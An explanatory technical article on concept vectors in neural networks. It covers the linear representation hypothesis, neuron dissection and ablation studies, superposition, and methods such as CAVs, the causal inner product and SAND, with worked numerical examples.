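# Concept vectors in neural networks: how they are found and how they affect the output

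## Activations, directions and concepts

A concept vector is a direction inside a neural network that corresponds to an idea people have a word for, such as stripes, sadness, French or truth. Researchers compute these vectors to find out what information about an input the network represents. They also add or remove them while the network is running to change its output. Concept vectors are used with image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "zebra", and with language models, which predict the next piece of a text.

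### Neurons, vectors and a little geometry

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and outputs a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector. In a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) has its own activation vector at every layer, typically 768 to 12,288 numbers long according to Northeastern's *Week 2* course notes on steering. An image network repeats the same computations at every position in the picture, so "neuron" there usually means a channel, which is the full grid of results from one of those computations.

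Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions, and what each neuron responds to is a by-product. A single neuron therefore may not correspond to a concept, so researchers study directions, which can involve many neurons at once.

It takes 768 numbers instead of three to describe a point in 768-dimensional space, but the geometry is the same as in ordinary space. For example, a layer with three neurons might produce the activation vector a = (2, 1, 2) for some input. Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A concept vector for this layer might be d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1 and gives the second neuron zero weight.

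The dot product of a and d multiplies their matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8. It measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and people read it as the strength of the concept. The projection is the part of a that lies along d, which is 2.8 × d = (1.68, 0, 2.24). Subtracting it from a leaves (0.32, 1, −0.24), whose dot product with d is zero, so this removes the concept to the extent that d captures it. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, 2.8 / (3 × 1) ≈ 0.93. It ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to −1 for opposite ones. Cosine similarity ignores length, so doubling the activation to (4, 2, 4) leaves it unchanged but doubles the dot product to 5.6.

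We can also add a multiple of d to a. The vector a + 2d is (3.2, 1, 3.6), and its dot product with d is 4.8, which is 2 more than before. Steering a model means doing this kind of addition in the middle of its computation.

### The residual stream and the logits

Most current language models are transformers, and their layout makes it especially natural to describe activations in terms of directions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this layout in terms of a residual stream, a vector for each token that the layers update in turn. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, and every layer adds its result to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum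 of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, which amounts to taking many dot products at once. Elhage and colleagues draw a consequence that matters for concept vectors: one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The individual coordinates of the stream thus have no special standing, and looking for a concept in coordinate 412 has no more to recommend it than looking along any other direction. (Their account sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer.)

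At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row of weights per token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the final stream. If the final stream is (2, 1, 2), the row for "stripes" is (1, 0, 1) and the row for "spots" is (0, 2, 0), then the logit is 4 for "stripes" and 2 for "spots". The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, about 88 and 12 per cent if these were the only two tokens. An image classifier ends in much the same way, with one logit for each class.

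### What counts as a concept

As a working definition, a concept is a property that people can label in inputs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by a set of examples, such as pictures of curly hair and curly textures for "curly". The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's output classes, and the examples don't have to come from its training data. For some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. Language-model researchers more often use the word "feature", which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use broadly for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model.

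A concept vector depends on the labels used to find it, so two vectors with the same name may represent different things. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of "gender" looked at whether "king" can become "queen", while another looked at stereotypes in sentences about nurses. Labels also affect whether researchers find information that is already in the activations. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nanda and others of Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations, told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones on the same boards as "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

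The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent these properties as directions. Its strong form covers every feature a network uses. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to it, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form covers only some features. It is a much safer claim but nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim is properly testable only if it concerns one feature, in one model, at one location and on one dataset. Any result about a concept vector is best read as a claim of this narrow kind.

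### Detecting, representing, using

Suppose a researcher finds a direction whose dot product with a language model's activations is high for true statements and low for false ones. Saying that the model has a truth direction combines three claims that need different evidence.

The detection claim is that the vector separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. High accuracy on labelled examples not used to compute the vector is enough to support this claim. But a vector can easily pass this test by accident. For example, if the true statements in the dataset happen to be shorter than the false ones, a vector for sentence length will pass.

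The representation claim is the stronger claim that the network itself uses this direction to encode the concept. To support it, a researcher can change only the concept in an input and check that the activations shift the same way each time across contexts. Good separation does not guarantee a consistent shift. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) treats linear separability as a distinct property, which is widely confirmed in modern models but may hold without any consistent direction suited to manipulation.

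*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts an activation pattern as representing a property only if the pattern can also misrepresent it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, illustrates this with people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain region responds to outlets just as it does to faces, correlation alone would make it a detector of "faces or outlets", which is never wrong. Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume that its task is to find faces. By the same reasoning, a real truth direction should give a high reading on a false statement that the model goes on to affirm.

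The use claim is that later layers compute the output partly from the activation's component along this direction. Evidence for it has to come from intervening on the activation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a simple way to test a candidate vector for grammatical number by editing the activation for "these" from plural to singular and seeing whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples" as the next word. Another test is to remove the information. If the model relies on it, removal should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it.

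Experiments are needed to find out how much of the information detectable in a network's activations affects its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger and colleagues, 2021) compares detection with use in a network that judges how the meanings of two sentences relate. Probes measured where the activations carried the relation between matching phrases in the two sentences. Swapping activations between inputs then showed that this information affected the output at only a small number of locations. Geiger and colleagues judged interventions far more discriminating than probes. The probes used on Othello-GPT could in principle have detected information that the model doesn't use, but when the activations were altered using those probes, the model predicted different moves.

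An intervention that changes the output shows that something along the direction matters, but not what it is. Baker and colleagues mention the frog's optic tectum, which responds to small moving dark spots and makes the frog snap at prey. Biologists have known its causal role for decades but still disagree about what exactly it represents. To support a convincing claim that a network uses a concept, an intervention therefore needs to change the output in the specific way expected for that concept and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

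Some accounts of representation require that the information be used. Baker and colleagues sort the literature by whether a representation must merely carry information, carry it in a usable format, or actually be used, and they do not endorse one view. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects that machine-learning researchers apply the word to almost anything between input and output. His own conditions include a causal role in behaviour. He gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printing works but does not represent the ink for a person who only navigates by it. This standard is reasonable for a philosophical account, but for judging experiments it is more practical to treat representation and use as separate claims, because a study can show a consistent shift in the activations without testing whether it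 affects the output.

### From distributed patterns to concept activation vectors

The idea that a network can represent a thing as a pattern of activity over many units is older than deep learning. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted this distributed scheme, where each unit takes part in many patterns, with a local scheme, where each thing has its own unit. They valued the distributed scheme because it generalises automatically. For example, a network might learn that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the chimpanzee pattern. Because the gorilla pattern is similar, its effects change too.

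Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the vectors that a language model had learned for single words. They found that a relation such as male to female corresponds to a roughly constant offset between vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". This arithmetic is less reliable than the example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75 per cent on analogies of this kind but below 30 per cent on a larger and more varied test.

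Kim and colleagues (preprint 2017, conference paper 2018) extended the idea from words to the hidden layers of image classifiers and called the result a concept activation vector, or CAV. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of, for example, striped pictures from those of random pictures. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Their main purpose was TCAV, a test of how sensitive a class score is to a concept. They also ranked pictures of stripes by cosine similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three all showed pinstripes, which suggests that a concept vector can readily pick up associations in its examples.

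The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after Elhage and others used the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers with the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

### Overlapping names

With the growth came a tangle of terms, some naming a recipe for a vector and others a job that it does.

| Name | What the vector is | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
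| Concept activation vector (CAV) | The perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary between examples with and without the concept | Detecting a concept, testing an output's sensitivity to it |
| Probe direction | The weights of a linear probe; the same object as a CAV if the classifier and data are the same | Detecting a concept |
| Steering vector | Any vector that someone adds to activations while the model runs, often a mean difference (average activation with the concept minus average without) | Changing the output |
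| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One of many directions that a second network learns, without labels, for rebuilding activations from a few parts at a time | Cataloguing what a layer encodes |
| Feed-forward weight vector | The fixed weights through which one neuron in a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream | Explaining what that neuron contributes |

Some papers on language models also call the feed-forward weight vectors "concept vectors". These vectors are model parameters, so they are the same for every input. Researchers name each one after looking at which tokens it promotes, rather than computing it from examples of a concept. The term "feature" is also ambiguous. Yetman notes that it sometimes refers to a property in the world and sometimes to what represents that property inside the network.

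Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why a mean difference and a probe direction are different mathematical objects, even though each is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector. A mean difference is a displacement from one point in activation space to another, while a probe assigns each point a score. Suppose both are (1, 0, 1), and someone rewrites the network to double the first neuron's activation and adjusts later weights to keep the outputs the same. The displacement becomes (2, 0, 1), but the probe must become (0.5, 0, 1) to keep its scores the same. The two vectors now point in different directions, although the network computes the same function.

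## Neurons that respond to concepts, and why concepts spread across them

The simplest concept vector has a 1 for one neuron and a 0 for all the others, so reading the concept means reading that neuron. Much of the early work on concepts inside networks searched for such vectors by examining one neuron at a time, and found many neurons that seemed to match a word.

### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

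In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a systematic way to search image networks for neurons that respond to concepts. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of these concepts are marked pixel by pixel. The procedure for each neuron (called a channel in the previous section) is as follows.

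1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map, which is the grid of its activations across the picture.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either marked or labelled. Both counts run over the whole collection.
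5. Give the neuron the name of the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 800, and 300 pixels are in both. Together they cover 1,500 pixels, so the score is 300 / 1,500 = 0.2. A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when only about 8 per cent of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the scores are better suited to comparing networks than to establishing that a given neuron detects lamps. A neuron may also respond to something that Broden has no label for.

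In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that the researchers had trained to recognise places, human raters found 194 of 256 neurons interpretable. They accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names for those neurons, compared with 91 per cent of names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic names, partly because Broden has few labels for simple colours and textures.

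Concepts in the AlexNet layer line up with single neurons much more often than with arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues found this when they tested a 2013 report by Szegedy and others that random combinations of neurons were just as interpretable as individual ones. They randomly rotated the layer's 256 axes and ran the same procedure on the new axes. The number of distinct concepts with a matching axis fell by 80 per cent, even though the rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it.

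Individual neurons can respond to concepts even though, as noted earlier, the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no special standing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. Rotating the axes before such a function changes the result, so these layers have what the paper calls a privileged basis. This makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Convolutional layers and the feed-forward layers of transformers have a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not.

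### What happens when the neurons are removed

A high overlap score supports only the claim that a neuron detects a concept. To test whether the network uses such neurons, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched neurons off in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied mainly the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. One of these neurons responded to aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not among the training labels. A threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy on a different set of images, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

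To remove a neuron, the researchers set its output to zero. They then measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others. When they removed neurons one at a time, the four that lowered accuracy on ski resorts the most were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four together cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. When the researchers kept only those 20 neurons and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7 per cent, while accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1 per cent. Ski resorts were typical, as removing the 20 most important neurons for each class cut accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 per cent.

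Removing a single neuron changes overall accuracy only slightly, so it is easy to underrate the neuron's importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore scores each neuron by the largest drop in accuracy its removal causes for any one class, and reports that neurons carry information specialised to a subset of classes.

These experiments are good evidence that the network uses particular neurons for particular scenes, but weaker evidence that it uses the concepts the neurons are named after. The researchers chose the neurons for their effect on "ski resort", and the idea that they matter because of snow and mountains is based on the overlap scores. The evidence is more direct in a network that generates pictures, because changing the neurons changes the output in the way their concepts would lead us to expect. Removing 20 tree neurons erased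 more than half of the tree pixels, left other objects intact and filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door neurons added doors to buildings in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. However, the researchers had to change 20 neurons at once to get these effects.

### The sentiment neuron and the Spider-Man neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the best-known single neuron in a language model. The model was a recurrent network, a design that predates transformers and updates one list of activations as it reads. It had 4,096 neurons and learned to predict the next byte (usually one character) in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels marking which were favourable. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on its activations to recognise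 favourable reviews, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and noticed that one neuron stood out.

A threshold on that neuron alone classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy. Using all 4,096 neurons raised this only to 92.88 per cent. Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value while the model wrote reviews. A value of 1 produced favourable reviews and −1 produced unfavourable ones, though the unfavourable reviews sometimes contained favourable sentences. This was an early case of steering with a concept vector, which here was the axis of a single neuron.

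In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons for more abstract concepts in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. They compared such neurons to ones found in the human brain. According to *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, researchers in 2005 reported a human neuron that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors.

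OpenAI described most neurons in this version of CLIP as readily interpretable and showed that one could exploit them. A neuron for finance responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and activating it was enough to make CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They also couldn't break the concept down neatly into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP represented the information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

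### One neuron, several concepts

A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some subtle property, they generated images that strongly activate the neuron. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

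Polysemantic neurons make it hard to follow a network's computation. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They also make ablation results harder to interpret, because switching off the cat-and-car neuron to study cats also affects how the network processes cars.

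Researchers often name a neuron after what they see in the pictures that activate it most strongly. Those pictures may share a clear theme that is missing from pictures that activate the neuron less strongly, so the name can hide how poorly the neuron matches the concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found that in many pictures of dogs, the activation of even the best single neuron for "dog" never rose above its threshold, so the neuron failed to pick out any part of the dog.

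Net2Vec compared single neurons with combinations of neurons. For each concept in the Broden dataset, it learned one weight per neuron in a layer of AlexNet, so that the weighted sum of the thresholded activations marked the pixels showing the concept. These weights form a concept vector, and choosing a single neuron amounts to setting all the other weights to zero. On pictures held back from training, the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 76 to 92 per cent of concepts, depending on the layer. On the easier task of deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in the picture, it did so for 85 to 90 per cent. In the last layer, most of the concepts for which the combination did worse had 20 or fewer training pictures, which suggests that there was too little data to learn the weights.

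It is no surprise that a combination of neurons does better, since it has more weights to adjust. The number of neurons needed is more informative. When Fong and Vedaldi allowed only the most heavily weighted neurons, recognition accuracy levelled off at about 15 neurons for scenes and around 50 for most other kinds of concept. For marking pixels, performance peaked at 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours, out of 256 in the layer. So a typical concept involves a good number of neurons, but far from all of them.

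Neurons were also shared between concepts. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of neurons were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts on the pixel task. Some neurons match several concepts because they respond to a single concept that the Broden dataset has no label for. For example, one neuron in the last layer was the best match for sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals.

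The two views of a layer are often compatible. For about 82 per cent of concepts in the last layer, neurons that detected the concept well alone also tended to get larger positive weights in the combination. A neuron that counts as a dog detector in *Network Dissection* usually has one of the larger weights in the concept vector for "dog".

### Splitting a neuron into concept vectors

The other neurons in a layer should help tell apart the concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues used this idea in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023). They took the 100 pictures that most activated one neuron in Inception V3, a later image classifier, and looked at the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the same layer. A clustering algorithm grouped pictures with similar activation vectors. After dropping outliers and any group of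 fewer than five pictures, the researchers averaged the activation vectors in each remaining group and scaled each average to length 1.

Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes. The method gave one vector for each, and the pictures with the largest projections on each vector showed only apples or only sports. Three pictures of net-like patterns also activated the neuron, but they were too few to keep as a group. The number of concepts found in a neuron depends partly on how different the researcher requires two groups to be before the algorithm keeps them apart. For a neuron that responded to underwater scenes, this setting determined whether the method found one concept or two (scuba divers and everything else).

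Eight people then looked at sets of pictures for vectors from the first eight neurons in the layer. They always spotted a picture that belonged to a different vector, and they agreed with the proposed names 97 per cent of the time. This was a small test of whether the groups look coherent, and the researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the classifier uses the new directions. A vector averaged over pictures of apples also includes whatever nearly all pictures have in common, because the method doesn't subtract the average for pictures without apples.

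### From a concept vector back to neurons

Researchers can also start with a concept vector and look for the neurons associated with it. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, did this for GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer language model from 2019. They averaged the last layer's activation vectors over 2,000 example texts to get a vector for a concept such as male stereotypes, and fed it into the model in place of a word's embedding. They then switched off each feed-forward neuron in turn and measured how much the probabilities of chosen words changed. For male stereotypes, they looked for neurons that affected "he", "father" and "king" more than "she", "mother" and "queen".

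To measure the effects, the researchers gave the model short biographies and checked whether it put more probability on masculine or feminine words next. The unmodified model favoured words matching the person's gender for 98.4 per cent of men and 95.1 per cent of women. Switching off one "male" neuron lowered the figure for men to 69.2 per cent, and switching off 11 lowered it to 5.0 per cent. The figure for women rose to 99.2 per cent. Switching off "female" neurons had the opposite effect.

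It is less clear what these neurons represent. Kavuri and colleagues both selected and tested them by their effect on gendered words. A neuron that raises the logit of "he" in every context would pass both steps. Removing it would make the model choose "she" whenever the two logits were close, so the model would make mistakes about men but not women, as it did. The result shows that the neurons have a strong causal effect on which gendered words the model chooses, but doesn't show that removing them stops the model from telling men from women.

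Their test on hate speech has a more serious problem. After they switched off ten neurons, the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences fell to about 0.000005. Picking one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at random would give 0.00002, about four times as much. The model may well have lost much more than its knowledge of hate speech, but the evaluation included no harmless sentences for comparison.

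### Superposition with three concepts

One explanation for why training produces neurons that mix unrelated concepts is that there are more concepts worth representing than there are neurons. Olah and colleagues used the term superposition for a network storing more concepts than a layer has neurons, along directions that are not quite perpendicular.

For example, a layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the best we can do for three concepts is to place their directions 120 degrees apart, such as (0.87, 0.5) for "striped", (−0.87, 0.5) for "furry" and (0, −1) for "round". Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The next layer detects each concept by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with that concept's direction and passing the result through a rectifier.

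| Concepts present | Activation vector | Readings for striped, furry, round | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Striped and furry | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, its reading is correct, because the rectifier sets the false readings of −0.5 for the other two to zero. When two are present, each reduces the other's reading to half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and all three readings are zero. The second neuron is also polysemantic, since its activation is 0.5 for either "striped" or "furry" alone.

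Whether this reduces the error depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others, and the error is the sum of squared differences between the readings and the true values. If the network gives two concepts perpendicular directions and ignores the third, the error is 1 whenever the third is present, so the average error is p. With three directions, the error is 0 when at most one concept is present, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are. The average is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. For p = 0.5 this is 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 from ignoring one concept. For p = 0.1 it is 0.0165, about a sixth of the 0.1 from ignoring one. The two options have the same average error at about p = 0.46.

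### Sparsity in the toy models

Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements arise during training without being designed. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it through a rectifier. One experiment used five features of differing importance and two dimensions. The researchers varied the features' sparsity, the fraction of the time that each is absent.

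When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. Features in opposite directions have a dot product of −1, so the rectifier separates them perfectly unless both are present. At 90 per cent sparsity, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31. The rectifier doesn't remove this positive interference, so it stays in the output unless the network first subtracts a constant.

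Elhage and colleagues found that features enter superposition suddenly rather than gradually, and that both neurons that respond to a single feature and polysemantic neurons can form. Small networks could also do simple computations on features in superposition, such as taking absolute values. They suggest that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, but say it is very unclear how much of their results from toy models carries over to real networks.

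Geometry makes the idea more plausible for large networks than for small ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known lower limit on overlap. Among n directions in m dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) in size. For three directions in two dimensions, this limit is √(1/4) = 0.5, so the arrangement above is the best possible. For 50,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, it is only 0.015. If overlaps were this small, one other concept at full strength would barely disturb a reading. A hundred of them, with overlaps of random sign, would typically shift it by about 0.15, so sparsity still matters.

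For large n, the limit approaches 1/√m, so the squared overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Liu and colleagues found that the error in toy networks with strong superposition fell in the same way, roughly halving when the number of dimensions doubled. They report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and fit these predictions. These models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap between tokens is unavoidable. It is harder to count how many concepts of the kind people name share that space.

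A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. This happens if it has exactly as many concepts as neurons, and the concepts' directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. A rotation can then give each concept its own axis. No rotation can do this for 50,000 concepts in a layer of 4,000 neurons, which is why sparse autoencoders learn many more directions than there are neurons.

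### The linear representation hypothesis, stated precisely

Both the toy models and the vector arithmetic of the previous section assume that concepts combine in a particular way. Elhage and colleagues write it as a formula. If concepts 1, 2 and so on have directions d₁, d₂, … and are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation vector is

a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

The linear representation hypothesis in this form claims that concepts combine by addition and that a concept's intensity scales its vector. Under the first claim, making a picture furry moves the activation by the same vector whether or not the picture is also striped. Under the second, a very sad sentence should lie further along the direction for "sad" than a slightly sad one, without changing direction. Concepts that a network arranges in a circle, like the days of the week, break the second claim if we treat each as one direction.

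The formula requires only the step from concept strengths to activations to be linear. Working out from pixels that an animal is furry still takes many nonlinear steps. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect activations to be linear in concept strengths. A neuron in the next layer first computes a dot product, so it can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. Superposition is also compatible with the hypothesis. In the example with three concepts, the activations add up exactly as the formula requires, and only the readings are inaccurate.

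The formula doesn't specify how to find the directions in a language model or how to compare them. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch addressed both questions in 2023 in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start with counterfactual pairs, words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". Subtracting the row for "king" in the unembedding matrix from the row for "queen" gives a difference vector. Each logit is the dot product of a word's row with the final residual stream, so the dot product of the difference vector with the stream is the gap between the two logits. This gap determines how much more likely the model is to output "queen" than "king". If the hypothesis is right, the difference vectors for all pairs that differ in the same concept should point in roughly the same direction. The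 researchers found this for nearly all of the 27 concepts they tried in LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta.

This kind of direction measures gender in the next word. Steering requires a different vector, one that makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" when added to the stream, but leaves unrelated choices alone, such as the choice between English "king" and French "roi". Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if either can vary freely without changing the other, as gender and language can here.

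### Which directions count as perpendicular

Ordinary angles between the rows of the unembedding matrix don't affect what the model does. As with the doubled neuron at the end of the previous section, stretching every row along some axis and shrinking the stream to match changes the angles but none of the logits. Whether two concepts have perpendicular directions, in the ordinary sense, is therefore a poor test of whether they are separable.

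Park and colleagues therefore define a different measure, the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. It replaces u · v with uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows for the whole vocabulary. C measures how widely the rows spread along each axis and how the axes vary together. Stretching the rows also changes C, and the two effects cancel, so the inner product stays the same.

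Suppose a stream has two dimensions, and the rows have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Let the direction from "male" to "female" be u = (2, 1) and the direction from English to French be v = (2, −1). The ordinary dot product is 4 − 1 = 3 and the cosine similarity is 0.6, so the concepts look related. The causal inner product divides the first term by 4, which gives 1 − 1 = 0.

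If we steer the model by adding u itself to the stream, the score for "female" rises by u · u = 5, but the score for "French" also rises, by 3. If we add C⁻¹u = (0.5, 1) instead, the score for "female" rises by 2 and the score for "French" does not change. Multiplying by C⁻¹ therefore turns a vector that measures a concept into one that changes it without affecting concepts that can vary separately from it. This assumes that concepts that can vary separately are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, which is reasonable for gender and language but less obvious for many other pairs.

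### Concepts without matching word pairs

Few concepts have pairs of words that differ only in that concept. There is no list of such pairs for sarcasm or honesty, for example, and the same word may be honest in one context and not in another. Trung Nguyen and Yan Leng extended the approach to such cases in 2025, in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Their method, SAND (Sum of Activation-base Normalized Difference), uses pairs of whole texts with and without the concept, and takes the difference between their activation vectors instead of between two unembedding rows.

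SAND treats each difference as a noisy observation of one true direction. It first changes coordinates, a step that plays a similar role to the causal inner product. It then scales each difference to length 1, adds them up and scales the sum to length 1. If the observed directions follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the true one (roughly a symmetric bell curve for directions), the result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the direction that makes the observations most probable.

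The scaling stops a few large differences from dominating the average. Suppose two pairs of texts give the differences (3, 0) and (0, 1). Their plain average is (1.5, 0.5), which points mostly along the first axis. If each difference is scaled to length 1 before averaging, and the average is then scaled to length 1 too, the result is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes. This helps if the larger difference came from an irrelevant change in the text, but hurts if it came from a clearer example of the concept.

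The method assumes that a single true direction exists, so it returns one for almost any set of pairs, even pairs that have nothing in common. The length of the average before the final scaling gives some indication of how well the differences agree. It is 1 if they all agree, 0.71 for the two perpendicular differences above, and close to 0 if many differences point in unrelated directions.

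## Computing a concept vector from labelled examples

SAND is one of many methods for computing a concept vector from labelled examples. In all of them, a researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, runs them through the network, records the activations at one place and computes a direction. The methods differ in how they compute the direction, and two of them can give very different directions for the same activations.

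### Choosing examples and recording activations

The examples without the concept, called negative examples, matter as much as those with it, because a concept vector describes a contrast. A vector for "striped" computed by comparing striped fabrics with spotted ones will point away from spots as well as towards stripes. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) applied CAVs to skin cancer diagnosis and found that the choice of negative examples could substantially change a vector's meaning. For CAVs, the negative examples are usually random pictures of the kind the network normally processes. For language models, researchers often write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as "The film was wonderful" and "The film was dreadful". Subtracting one text's activation vector from the other's then largely cancels whatever the two texts share.

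The next choice is which token's activations to record. In most language models, a token's activation vector contains information only about that token and earlier ones, so the vectors for "The film was" are identical in the two texts and can't distinguish them. Many researchers use the last token because its vector can contain information about the whole text. This works less well in early layers, where attention has copied little information between tokens. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses activations from the tokens of the concept word itself.

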